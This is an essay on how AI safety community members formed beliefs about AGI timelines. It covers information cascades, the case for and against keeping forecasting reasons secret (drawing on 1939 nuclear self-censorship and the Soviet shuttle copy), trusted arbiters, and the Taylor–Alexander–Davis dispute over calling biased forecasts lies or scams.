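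His advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because much of what looks like public information about AGI is other people's behaviour. For example, someone who has seen no secret evidence may still notice that a dozen respected friends have changed careers.

### The herd and the jaguar

Pace had worried about this for some time. Earlier in 2019 he and a colleague had offered up to $800 in prizes for work on information cascades, in which people copy one another's visible choices until agreement stops being informative. Half the money came through Metaculus AI, a forecasting platform that wanted to help the AI safety community avoid such cascades.

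In December, answering Riceissa's question about the leaders of MIRI and CFAR, Pace wrote that a number of people seemed to believe in short timelines because they had seen leaders getting scared. He compared them to a herd running from a jaguar, where most of the animals don't stop to look because they trust that the others have a good reason to run. He had seen the same thing on British railways, where 50 people waiting for a cancelled train would all move to another platform although only a few could see the departure board. Once, when he was first off a train at an unfamiliar station, he guessed which way to go and walked confidently, and everyone followed him.

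Pace thought it was often rational to follow the herd, but he was worried because this herd's leaders were secretive about why they thought human-level AI was near. His examples of people who relied on others were Arnold, who had been open about it, and another forum user, who took short timelines very seriously but had never worked out an explicit model.

### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how a group can go wrong in this way even if every member reasons perfectly. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, and can see the choices of everyone before them but not their signals.

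Suppose people choose in turn between "AGI will come early" and "AGI will come late". Both are equally likely at the start, and each person has a private signal that is right 60 percent of the time. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows their signal, so the second can infer that signal from the first person's choice. If the second person's signal matches it, they make the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

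Now suppose the first two people both chose "early" and the third has a signal pointing to "late". The third person can compare how likely those two choices were in each case:

- If AGI really will come early, the first person chooses "early" with probability 0.6. The second then does so with probability 0.8, which is 0.6 for an agreeing signal plus half of 0.4 for the coin. Both choose "early" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
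- If AGI will come late, the first person chooses "early" with probability 0.4 and the second follows with probability 0.7, which is 0.4 plus half of 0.6. Both choose "early" with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

The two choices therefore favour "early" by a ratio of 0.48 to 0.28, or about 1.7. The third person's own signal favours "late" by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Since 1.7 is larger, the third person should ignore their own signal and choose "early". The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen "early" with either signal, so they learn nothing from that choice and face the same decision, as does everyone after them.

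On the same figures, about 37 percent of cascades settle on the wrong answer. The first two people agree on the right answer 48 percent of the time and on the wrong one 28 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third person chooses as if they were the first. Each new pair has the same odds, so the share of cascades that are wrong is 0.28 divided by 0.76. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than one in a thousand.

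A member of a cascade is right 63 percent of the time, even if thousands of people have joined it, compared with 60 percent for a person who ignored everybody else. If 101 people could pool their signals and go with the majority, they would be right about 98 percent of the time, but in a cascade nearly all of that evidence stays private. More accurate signals reduce the problem without removing it. When each signal is right 80 percent of the time, one cascade in seven is still wrong.

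Perfect reasoners would know that their agreement was weak evidence and would stay at 63 percent, but real people may not. Someone who saw eight people choose "early" and counted each choice as an independent signal would arrive at 96 percent. Such double counting could produce the high confidence that Riceissa had heard about, even if nobody lied or had much evidence.

### Does the model fit?

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of research, cites cases of people following others into bad decisions when the stakes were high. Patients waiting for a transplant turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. In experiments, financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own information. So expertise and strong motives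 to get the answer right are not enough to prevent herding.

Members of the AI safety community had some advantages over the people in the model, because they could talk to one another, change their minds and give probabilities. In the model, exact probabilities would prevent a cascade. If the second person says 69 percent, their signal must agree with the first person's, and if they say 50 percent, it must disagree, so the third person can recover both signals. A listener can't do this with a vague phrase such as MIRI's "medium-to-high probability" or with a friend's decision to leave a job.

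Wrong cascades can form and last forever even when people share evidence in confidence. In one variant of the model, each person sees all the earlier choices and also learns the private signal of the person just before them. Wrong cascades remain possible because each signal is shared with only one other person.

Publishing evidence is much more effective, because a cascade rests on so little evidence. Suppose someone in an "early" cascade publishes a single signal pointing to "late", no more reliable than anybody else's. The next person whose own signal points to "late" now has two signals on that side, with a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. This outweighs the 1.7 in favour of "early", so that person chooses "late". Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed that even a small amount of new information can dislodge people from a cascade. The mathematics therefore supports Taylor on one practical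 point, that discouraging a doubter from publishing technical arguments can deprive the group of evidence that would have changed many minds.

It also gives a reason to value dissenters even when they are wrong. If people occasionally ignore what others have done and act only on their own evidence, the group can avoid settling permanently on a wrong answer. Taylor's disagreement with her colleagues at MIRI was useful to them in this sense, provided they knew her reasons.

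### Public reasons and private confidence

Rob Bensinger's reply to Riceissa, which quoted MIRI's public statements, is the best argument that MIRI was not simply part of a herd. Outsiders had more to go on than the leaders' behaviour. Pace, despite his worries, said Yudkowsky's essays contained plenty of reasons to think AGI could come within a decade.

An anonymous post linked from the question had claimed that MIRI's leaders got their short timelines from one outside researcher, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Another respondent called the idea that people at MIRI deferred to him on timelines "not even remotely reasonable". If the leaders had taken their timelines from him, their agreement would have added little evidence beyond his own opinion.

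Riceissa objected that the public quotations did not match what he had heard privately. Yudkowsky argued in his essay that nobody could know when AGI would come, so the essay could hardly explain why anyone would be highly confident that it was close. Any such confidence must have come from private evidence or other people's confidence, or been misreported.

Riceissa had "at least two sources", and their value depends on where they got their information. Suppose each report is twice as likely if the leaders were confident as if they weren't, and that Riceissa initially put the probability that they were confident at 20 percent. Two independent reports would raise it to 50 percent, but only to 33 percent if both sources had heard about the same conversation from the same person. He did not say how they knew, perhaps because they had spoken in confidence, and readers of the thread had no way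 to find out.

The disagreement continued into 2021, when two other members of the community, Eli Tyre and Daniel Kokotajlo, gave different accounts of why people around them expected AGI soon. Tyre described a lot of social proof, meaning people took the beliefs of those around them as evidence, while Kokotajlo saw people with detailed models of how AI would develop.

Both could have been describing the same community accurately. A few people may have built models while many others adopted their conclusions, so an observer's impression would depend on whom they talked to. A detailed model also doesn't show that its owner reached the answer independently. Suppose a forecaster multiplies five uncertain quantities and raises each by 15 percent to get closer to a respected colleague's answer. Each adjustment looks harmless, but together they double the result. Similarly, two forecasters who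 agree because they used the same published estimate of one crucial quantity give a listener less evidence than two independent forecasters would.

A listener could learn more by asking each forecaster what they believed before hearing anyone else's estimate, and which inputs they chose themselves. Arnold volunteered part of this when he admitted how much of his estimate came from people he respected. Few others left such a record, so it is impossible to tell how many independent judgements produced the community's apparent agreement.

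## When is it reasonable to keep the reasons secret?

A forecaster can have good reasons for refusing to explain a forecast. In a reply to Taylor, Vaniver gave the example of a researcher who notices that two existing techniques, neither impressive alone, would probably work very well together, and who therefore expects AGI ten years sooner than she did before. If she publishes her reasoning, somebody may combine the techniques and bring AGI closer.

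*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, names several dangers of this kind. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already in print, which can show an adversary with countless options which ones are worth trying. The suggestion to combine X and Y would be an idea hazard if nobody had thought of it, and could still be an attention hazard if it had already appeared in an obscure paper.

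Vaniver admitted that a forecaster who told nobody their reasons would never hear if other people had already tried to combine X and Y and found that it didn't work. He thought private discussion was much better than none for this reason, but he wasn't convinced that public discussion would be much better still.

### What the physicists kept quiet

Vaniver compared AGI with early nuclear research. He wrote that openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible would have had downsides, and that secrecy was sensible. The history only partly supports him.

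Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected him of wanting to make money. The mechanisms he had in mind at the time would indeed not have worked.

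Szilard tried again in January 1939, when he learned that uranium atoms could split. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" A chain reaction was possible only if each split released more than one neutron, and by mid-March the Columbia physicists put the number at about two. Szilard's allies then cabled Paris, where a team under Frédéric Joliot was doing the same work. They suggested that physicists still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

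Leading American and British physicists agreed to self-censorship, but Joliot refused. The attempt then largely collapsed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. Publication continued freely for about another year, except for a few papers that their authors withheld, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project.

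MIRI had been interested in Szilard as a possible model for people worried about AI, and published a study of him by Katja Grace. MIRI wrote in its summary, *New report* (2015), that Joliot's paper on neutron emission caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

Later secrecy was more effective. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a colleague found that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them, and Columbia's physicists kept the measurement secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe's own measurement was discouraging, and researchers there gave up on graphite, a cheap form of carbon. MIRI concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference, because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

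This history supports Vaniver's view that a published result can speed up a dangerous technology. It also shows that experts can easily misjudge the danger, so scientists who publish whatever looks harmless can make a serious mistake. Fermi, Joliot's team and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr all doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon. By Weart's account, they were right about the bombs people then imagined, made from tons of natural uranium. But nobody had seriously considered separating enough of uranium's rare fissionable form for a bomb, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium.

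The possibility of nuclear weapons, Vaniver's example, was public almost from the start. In February 1939 an American science news service ran a headline about the prospect of an explosive chain reaction and quoted Fermi as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible. The secrets physicists later kept were particular measurements and methods. Unlike the organisation in Taylor's story, which offered outsiders only its conclusion, Szilard told the people he wanted to silence why he was asking, and his scheme would have let them keep checking one another's results.

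The silence also helped alert the Soviet Union to the research. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin, recommending that the Soviet Union resume its own research, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The Nuclear Museum also lists the letter in its Flerov timeline. Soviet intelligence was reporting on the Western project too, so the letter was not the only warning.

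### Does strategy give away technical facts?

Taylor agreed that people should often keep specific technical details of a dangerous technology secret. She objected to secrecy about strategy, such as when AGI might arrive and how people should prepare. She considered three possibilities, which were that people interested in these questions should have better beliefs about them, worse beliefs, or exactly the beliefs they already have. She argued that anyone who wants them to have better beliefs should favour public discussion in general, even if a few conversations do harm. Someone who wants their beliefs to be worse should give them a good argument for that, and until they hear one, they have reason to think that person is acting against their interests.

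A LessWrong user called dxu answered that this was only a starting presumption, which specific evidence that a topic is dangerous could outweigh. Dxu said the same argument would sound just as sensible about almost any other subject. Taylor had partly allowed for this, accepting that some strategic topics might have to be closed one day if someone first made a good public case for it.

Vaniver doubted that anyone could publish a strategy without revealing its technical basis, because "strategy implies details". For example, a plan that puts biosecurity first implies something about how dangerous biology is compared with other sciences. His historical example was the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified as a way to save money, though the figures didn't support this. By his account, the Soviets assumed the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built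 a copy to be ready. He thought that if there had been such a use, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't.

This story is broadly accurate. NASA had planned on dozens of flights a year, but the fleet never flew more than nine. Soviet analysts couldn't justify the shuttle economically, so they looked for a military explanation, including the possibility that it could swoop over Moscow and drop a nuclear bomb. They were partly right to suspect military involvement, since the US Air Force had influenced the design so that the shuttle could carry its satellites. But there was no hidden breakthrough. The Soviet copy, Buran, flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, and the programme ended in 1993.

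Vaniver is right that rivals can learn from a strategy, but the Soviets were reasoning from a spacecraft that anyone could see, so the Americans could not have stopped them from guessing by keeping their reasons secret. People can also try to infer an AI organisation's strategy when it suddenly changes what it researches or whom it hires. The Soviets guessed wrong, at great expense. If NASA had candidly explained why it wanted the shuttle, and the Soviets had believed it, they might have avoided that expense. This fits Taylor's warning that people who don't know one another's plans get scared. She pointed out that countries spy on each other partly to avoid unnecessary arms races.

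### Reasons for silence that are hard to state

Vaniver also thought that a person might be unable to explain why they wanted privacy. Suppose someone has five reasons but can easily give only three. If they list those three, listeners will think they have heard the whole case and may reject it. Listeners will know there is more to the case if the person says only that, on balance, it is better not to talk. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked why discussions about privacy should themselves be private. Vaniver gave the example of a student who hides some opinions to protect a future career as a government policy analyst. The student can't safely announce "I want to hide my views on X", because that admits there is something to hide.

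The example shows that such reasons exist, but this one concerns a career, the kind of personal incentive that Taylor thought distorted public discussion. It gives outsiders no reason to trust people who keep their reasons secret. There are also ways around the problem. Vaniver could say that he was giving three reasons out of five. A group can adopt a general rule before it has anything particular to hide, so that withholding one result doesn't mark it as important. MIRI did this when it made most of its research private by default.

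Taylor said she would not believe someone who claimed that a topic was dangerous and that even the abstract argument for silence was too dangerous to give. They could make that argument with historical cases or hypothetical examples, without revealing technical details. If they refused to do anything like this, she thought they should lose credibility, because they would be right only in a "possible but highly unlikely world". She thought the most likely alternative explanation was that they were acting as part of a clique that enjoys being on the inside, more than out of plain selfishness.

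Bostrom, who took dangerous information seriously, gave a similar warning. He wrote that policies that restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say the public mustn't examine their work. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who had observed that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings higher status.

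MIRI does fairly well by Taylor's standard. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares gave an abstract case for keeping research private and also listed the drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, and would get less scientific feedback from outsiders. He expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full. He also warned that he was describing how he thought about the decision, not trying to persuade every rational reader.

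Vaniver met the standard too, since his example of X and Y explains the danger without identifying either technique. Abstract examples are so easy to give that refusing to give one is quite a bad sign. Giving one is only a slightly good sign, because a group with no real secret could write it just as easily.

### Is it unfair to doubt an honest secret-keeper?

dxu imagined a researcher called Alice who has good grounds for thinking that a topic in AI strategy is dangerous. If people can't understand the danger without understanding the topic, she can share neither the information nor her reason for withholding it. Listeners who don't already trust her may decide that she is lying or rationalising to raise her own status. An honest and correct Alice must then either reveal something dangerous or suffer damage to her reputation that she hasn't earned. dxu was wary of creating such incentives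 in a field with so few researchers, and pointed out that this wasn't an insider's complaint, having no connection with MIRI or any other AI safety organisation.

Alice is also at a disadvantage in argument. Another comment in the thread described someone who thinks Alice's fears about biological weapons are overblown and publishes an essay saying that such weapons are very hard to use and that defences are a waste of money. Alice could refute it by listing the steps for killing thousands of people, but she would rather leave the error uncorrected. The public discussion will then make the evidence look more one-sided than it is.

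Some of this unfairness is unavoidable, as it is for an honest person selling a used car that buyers can't inspect. A donor who declines to fund Alice because they can't assess her work isn't accusing her of anything. dxu's complaint is stronger against people who treat her silence as proof of bad faith.

dxu's other objection was that pressure to justify every silence might damage the research itself, and it relied on a passage in which MIRI said that researchers must not have "walls within their own heads". Soares wrote that many of his colleagues flinched from new ideas when they hadn't yet considered whether those ideas might help people build more powerful AI. Checking took a lot of effort, so usually they hadn't. A researcher who looks only for ideas that are safe to share with everybody gives up the much larger number that are only probably safe. Under the new policy, MIRI's researchers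 could talk to one another first and consider the danger before publishing.

MIRI's evidence for this effect came mostly from its own researchers, who may have been inclined to approve of their institute's policy. But Bostrom mentioned a study that found a similar effect in the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. After the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members seemed to voice less dissent, and the quality of debate seemed to fall.

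There is a good reason to let people think aloud in private: someone can suggest that AGI is five years away, hear objections and drop the idea without having to defend it for years afterwards. This is a much weaker justification for withholding the reasons once the group has settled on a forecast and started asking for donations or giving career advice based on it.

### Ngo's four costs of silence

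Ngo accepted that publishing arguments like the one about X and Y had clear downsides, but thought a lack of good public discussion about timelines did too. Without it, he was concerned that safety researchers would be more likely to be wrong and so do less relevant research. He was generally sceptical of reasoning that nobody had written down and exposed to public scrutiny.

He also thought that silence wasted effort, because everyone had to work out the arguments again, along with why other people held their views and whom to trust. In Riceissa's thread about the leaders of MIRI and CFAR, for example, people spent much of the discussion comparing second-hand reports of what others believed. Working things out separately better protects estimates against information cascades, but only if people do the work instead of copying their friends.

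The third cost Ngo listed was that silence made it harder to build common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. For example, two laboratories might each be willing to slow down if they thought AGI was close and expected the other to slow down too. If each privately concludes that AGI is close but can't tell what the other thinks, neither will want to slow down first.

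Lastly, secrecy would damage the field's credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers. The safety community needed these people to listen, and many of them already associated short timelines with hype.

Ngo then pointed out that revealing a secret argument does less harm the more likely it is to be wrong. If X and Y don't fit together, telling people about them won't bring AGI any closer. Suppose that publishing a correct argument would do 100 units of harm, publishing a wrong one would do none, and keeping quiet would do 10. Then the forecaster should publish if the argument has less than a 10 percent chance of being right. Ngo thought most such arguments were probably wrong, since predicting the future is very hard. He doubted that safety researchers were better than thoughtful machine learning researchers at working out how AI would reach human level. Vaniver said he mostly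 agreed.

A forecaster who says "this is probably wrong, but it's too dangerous to publish" can justify secrecy only if the potential harm is very large. Someone who believes that AGI could end civilisation may well think it is. At 10,000 units of harm, the forecaster should keep quiet if the argument has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. But one published argument would usually change the date of AGI only slightly, so counting the whole catastrophe as the harm would be a mistake.

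A wrong argument can also be dangerous because part of it may be right. Combining X and Y might produce a much more powerful system, even if it falls well short of AGI. Similarly, the specific mechanisms in Szilard's early proposals would not have worked, but his general idea of a chain reaction was correct.

Ngo's example was the idea, already about two decades old, that an AI might repeatedly improve its own design and quickly become far more capable than people. Publishing this idea could have encouraged researchers to build such a system, but he thought that making the arguments public had clearly been right. This is less clear than he suggested, because although publication helped create the AI safety community, some of the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI also took these ideas seriously and went on to build the leading laboratories.

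### Publishing a forecast without all the reasons

Ngo proposed a compromise in which forecasters could publish their full probability distribution and say how much of it rested on technical views they wouldn't share. They would explain the rest of their reasoning, such as how long comparable technologies had taken. He saw very little downside to saying which types of reasoning had persuaded them, but he acknowledged that publishing even the general reasoning might help people who were trying to build more powerful AI.

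This would have been much better than phrases like "medium-to-high probability", although the share that rests on secret reasons is hard to define. Giving two probabilities would be clearer, one based only on public evidence and one based on everything the forecaster knows. Readers could then check the first and decide how much to trust the second.

However, the gap between the two numbers reveals how strong the secret evidence is. Suppose a forecaster says that public evidence supports a 20 percent chance of AGI within 20 years, but that their full estimate is 50 percent. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the forecaster must think the secret evidence has a likelihood ratio of four. A rival who trusts the forecaster learns that this evidence is worth looking for. If the full estimate were 22 percent, the ratio would be only about 1.1, and the rival would learn almost nothing. Partial disclosure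 is therefore safest when the secret evidence barely changes the forecast. Publishing a full estimate that differs greatly from the public one gives rivals a hint, and honest readers still can't check it.

### An arbiter whom both sides trust

Taylor also suggested that if Alice and Bob both trust Carol, Alice can show her evidence to Carol, who can then tell Bob how dangerous it is. Vaniver asked whether such generally trusted people existed. He had noticed that many of the people who came to mind were trusted because of private information, even if it was only that someone had talked to Carol and found her sensible. Bob may therefore have to take Carol on trust for much the same reasons he was asked to take Alice on trust. Taylor replied that Alice didn't need an arbiter whom everyone trusted, only one whom she and Bob both trusted, and that she could choose someone else to convince another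 doubter.

The physicists of 1939 had an arbiter of this sort. When Fermi and Szilard couldn't agree about publication, they took the question to George Pegram, a respected physicist who looked after the Columbia group. He took some time to decide, and Szilard's friends sent their cables to Paris in the meantime. The following year Pegram decided that the carbon measurement should stay secret. He was well placed to help because he understood the physics and both men already accepted his authority.

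Nobody had the same standing with the French. Weart reported that Joliot's team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. They might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. An AI safety organisation trying to convince sceptical machine learning professors would have a similar problem, because the professors would regard most of the people it trusted with its secrets as insiders.

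Tomáš Gavenčiak, another commenter, worried that a credible endorsement would itself be hazardous. In the earlier example, a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an organisation has strong secret evidence that AGI is near, and the organisation's own announcement raises that estimate to only 33 percent. If Carol would endorse 90 percent of strong evidence and, by mistake, 10 percent of weak evidence, then of 100 such organisations she would endorse 18 of the 20 with strong evidence and 8 of the other 80. Her endorsement would therefore raise the listener's estimate to 69 percent. But competing laboratories can do the same calculation, and the better Carol's judgement is, the more they learn from her endorsement. Bostrom noted that simply showing something to be possible can make others more likely to try to replicate it.

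Carol could speak only to Bob, although his friends may notice when he changes career. She could also agree to speak publicly only when the evidence was weak. This would be safe in any single case, but once people knew about the arrangement, they would take her silence as an endorsement. A trusted arbiter is therefore most useful for small private decisions, such as whether one donor should fund one organisation, and least useful for settling a public argument about when AGI will arrive.

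### Reasons that are only hard to explain

Rohin Shah, the newsletter writer, pointed out that people sometimes don't share their reasons because they are hard to convey. A researcher who has watched hundreds of experiments may expect a method to keep improving, much as an experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before the test results come back. Neither is hiding their reasons, but they couldn't fully explain them in a page of writing.

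Secret reasons and reasons that are only hard to explain look alike from outside, because in both cases an expert gives a date and little argument. But if a reason is only hard to explain, listeners can ask questions, work alongside the researcher for a few months or invite another expert to debate them in public. Secrecy rules out most of this, so an organisation should say which kind of reason it has. Mislabelling can make an intuition sound like a discovery or hide a decision to withhold the reason.

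MIRI's silence was a mixture of the two. Soares said that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing. In 2022 MIRI released a document that Eliezer Yudkowsky had drafted in 2017 about what a responsible AGI project would need. Rob Bensinger said that some staff had wanted to publish it for years but had never produced a revision they were happy with, so they released the draft mostly unchanged.

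Bensinger also said that MIRI was generally trying to share more of its thinking, because it had become less sure of the best way forward and thought that more candid conversation in the wider community would improve the chances of a good outcome. By then Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past research had failed, and they expected AGI too soon for research at that pace to matter. In 2018 Soares had argued that publishing MIRI's results was most dangerous if AGI was a long way off. By that reasoning, expecting AGI sooner weakened the case for secrecy, although Bensinger didn't give this as a reason for MIRI's greater openness.

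MIRI later turned towards policy and public outreach, a change readers discussed under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Secret reasons are of little use in that work because it depends on persuading people who haven't seen them.

Some donors wanted to know what the private research had achieved. In a later forum discussion of MIRI's fundraising, one user suggested that the institute list its safer projects with a breakdown of their costs, and share whatever details it safely could about the dangerous ones, such as the hours spent and the kind of project. A MIRI employee replied that the institute wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, and that secrecy wasn't why it published no complete list. Asked about successes and failures, the employee mentioned an ambitious research project from 2020 and 2021 that had produced essentially nothing. The employee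 still thought it had been the right bet, but didn't say what the idea was.

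## Is it fair to call a sincere but biased forecast a scam?

An organisation that keeps its evidence secret cannot easily prove its honesty, and outsiders have little evidence when they decide how to describe it. Taylor used "scam" in her title and called the belief that AGI was near a "lie", although she had said that most of those involved weren't consciously lying. Many readers who accepted her argument about incentives still objected to those words.

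Scott Alexander asked Jessica Taylor to imagine that he called her a liar who was trying to scam her readers and then, when she protested, said he was sure she believed what she wrote but probably had some bias, like everybody else. He expected that she would be offended, and he thought her essay switched in this way between accusing people of dishonesty and saying they were biased.

### Three states of mind and two words

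Alexander later described the disagreement in terms of three states: intentional deception, unintentional deception and complete honesty. Ordinary English has only "lie" and "not a lie", so unintentional deception has to be grouped with one of the other two. Alexander grouped it with honesty and kept "lie" for people who know that what they are saying is false, while Taylor grouped it with intentional deception.

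Three laboratory heads might each tell a donor that AGI is 15 years away. One privately expects it in 40 years. Another also used to say 40, but has talked herself into 15 over years of raising money. The third reached 15 after weighing the evidence as fairly as she could. The donor might write all three the same cheque. Taylor groups the speakers by their effect on the donor, who gets a distorted date from the first two, while Alexander groups them by what they know.

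Alexander's essay "Against Lie Inflation" begins with a friend who told him that she had abused her boyfriend. She meant that she had sometimes cried when he refused to do her a favour, which made him feel guilty. By her definition nearly everyone has abused somebody, so people can no longer use the word to warn others about someone dangerous. Alexander thought that "lie" would become just as uninformative if it included biased reasoning, because everyone is biased about something and would therefore count as a liar.

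Taylor hadn't gone that far, since bias comes in degrees and she was complaining about a serious case. But a wider definition of "liar" does make the word less informative. Suppose that out of 100 forecasters, 5 knowingly exaggerate, 45 have let their motives distort their predicted dates without noticing, and 50 are reasonably free of both faults. There are 5 liars by Alexander's definition and 50 by Taylor's. If a forecaster is called a liar in Taylor's sense, there is a 10 percent chance that they exaggerated deliberately, but a listener who assumes Alexander's sense will think it certain.

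That mistake was Alexander's second worry. He wrote that people are tempted to call lesser faults "lying" because everyone knows that lying is very bad. Accusers can then say they meant only the lesser fault, while the audience condemns the accused for lying in the usual sense. He also doubted that people would apply the wide definition fairly. They would have to decide how much bias counts as lying, and he expected them to call their opponents liars while excusing their friends' biases as ordinary human failings.

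His last argument was that he would listen to people who suggested he might be biased, but if they called him a liar he would get defensive and look for ways to attack them. This is in tension with the claim that widening the definition of "liar" would make the word meaningless, because nobody stays angry for long about a label that applies to everyone. Both can be true while most listeners still understand "liar" in the old sense, as they did in 2019.

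### Ponzi and Madoff

Taylor answered the objection about awareness by comparing inflated timelines to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones and calls it profit. The scheme needs more and more money and collapses when the money stops coming. Taylor pointed out that it works the same way regardless of what the operator knows.

A commenter called quanticle objected that Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had admitted knowing what he was doing. Madoff told the court in 2009 that he had known the scheme was wrong and criminal. He also said he had expected at the start to get himself and his clients out of it soon, so he deceived himself only about how it would end. It would be hard to run a Ponzi scheme unknowingly, because someone has to produce statements showing profits that nobody earned.

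A pyramid scheme, in which members earn money mainly by recruiting others, would have suited Taylor's argument better. Many recruiters sincerely believe in the scheme and bring in their own friends. People still call it a scam, but they think of most of its members as victims. The word "scam" can therefore apply even when very few of the people involved are lying, though listeners will usually assume that someone at the top knows the truth.

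Both comparisons have another problem. An auditor can identify a Ponzi scheme by tracing its payments, and most of its investors are bound to lose money. In 2019 nobody could audit a predicted date for AGI, and a forecast made for bad reasons can still come true.

quanticle also thought that accusations like Taylor's silence people. A forecaster accused of unconscious deception can't refute the charge by reporting what she believes, since her sincerity isn't in question, and the safest response is to stop giving dates. That would be a poor result for Taylor, who wanted more public discussion of timelines.

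### Should consequences decide what a word means?

Zack Davis replied to Alexander in October 2019 with "Maybe Lying Doesn't Exist". He too tended to frown on the wide use of "lie", but he thought Alexander's argument from anger was invalid. Davis imagined a man called Elijah who says things that mislead people who trust him, when he could reasonably have avoided it. Choosing a definition that spares Elijah's feelings doesn't make anyone less misled. Davis wrote that if the word would make Elijah furious, people have an incentive to hide their opinion of him, but no reason to change what "lying" means.

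Davis also thought that Alexander had worried only about accusers who shift from the mild sense of "lying" to the severe one, although a guilty person can shift the other way. He quoted Ruby Bloom, a LessWrong user who had once worked at a company that falsely told clients it already had a feature and that other clients were using it. Bloom thought the staff had also persuaded themselves that this wasn't lying. In the example of the 100 forecasters, 45 people with distorted dates could truthfully say "I didn't lie", and many listeners would take this to mean that their dates were sound.

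He also argued that motivated reasoning, unlike a simple mistake, responds to incentives, including blame. If people escape blame whenever they are unaware of what they are doing, they have a reason to stay unaware. Taylor put this more strongly in the comments, arguing that a community that blames only conscious deceit ends up under "rule by unconscious intent", because only people who can conveniently forget things can deceive without penalty.

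More tentatively, Davis suggested that the ordinary idea of lying might rest on bad psychology. People define a lie as a deliberate falsehood, but many of the statements they most want to call lies come from speakers who said something convenient without checking it. In 2014, Alexander himself called a Republican politician's claim a lie without knowing whether the politician had noticed the error. The politician had said that his opponent voted with President Obama's economic policies 97 percent of the time, but the figure covered all votes.

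Alexander answered that appeals to consequences are invalid only for questions of fact. If someone wants to build a house on a cliff, it's reasonable to tell them it might fall down. He compared defining a word to designing a programming language. If the designer requires a semicolon at the end of every line, many users will forget it and their programs will crash, which is a good reason to drop the rule. He thought reality limits how people can usefully define "lie" but leaves some choices that only consequences can settle. He also disputed the psychology, since guilty criminals often claim to be innocent while knowing they aren't. He said people already had the word "bias" for unconscious distortion.

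Another forum user noticed that Alexander's point about anger is partly about accuracy. If a word makes people too angry to think, they understand the world less well, and Davis wanted words to help people understand it. Davis accepted the semicolon example. He used the word "danger" to illustrate what he opposed. If people stopped applying it to something frightening, they might feel better, but they would be no safer and would have lost a way to talk about the risk.

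The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggested. Davis is right that nobody should redefine a word just to spare the feelings of the people it describes. But if most readers take "scam" to mean that somebody is knowingly cheating them, the word is a poor description of unconscious bias, whether or not it upsets anyone. Taylor thought ordinary usage preserved popular confusions, so she didn't accept it as the authority, but she allowed that it mattered in some contexts, such as newspaper articles. A title is surely another, since many people see it without reading the definitions that follow.

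During the argument, Davis accused Alexander of playing dumb for motivated reasons. Alexander denied it and cited the accusation as further evidence that people shouldn't use language that presumes they are good at detecting one another's secret motives. After the two talked, Davis said he needed to write another essay to explain his distinction properly. This suggests that Alexander's confusion was genuine, and that Davis had misread someone he knew despite having thought about self-deception for years.

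### Ten minutes or twenty

One of the most useful comments on Davis's essay was about being late. The commenter distinguished four cases, in three of which a person says "ten minutes" when the journey will take twenty. The cases differ mostly in how the person would answer if asked again in private, with nothing at stake. The last column of the table applies the same distinctions to AGI.

| What the late person does | Answer when asked privately | Commenter's verdict | A comparable forecaster |
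|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an excuse for the boss | Admits that it is false | Lie | Gives donors a date she knows she doesn't believe |
| Says "ten minutes" without thinking | "Twenty", immediately | Lie, but a white one | Repeats her employer's date, but would bet on a later one |
| Says "ten minutes" after a wishful estimate | "Ten", but finds the wishful parts on checking | Not a lie | Believes her early date, but finds on checking that she leaned early at several steps |
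| Says "ten minutes" after a careful estimate | "Ten", and can't easily find the error | Not a lie | Did careful work and was wrong |

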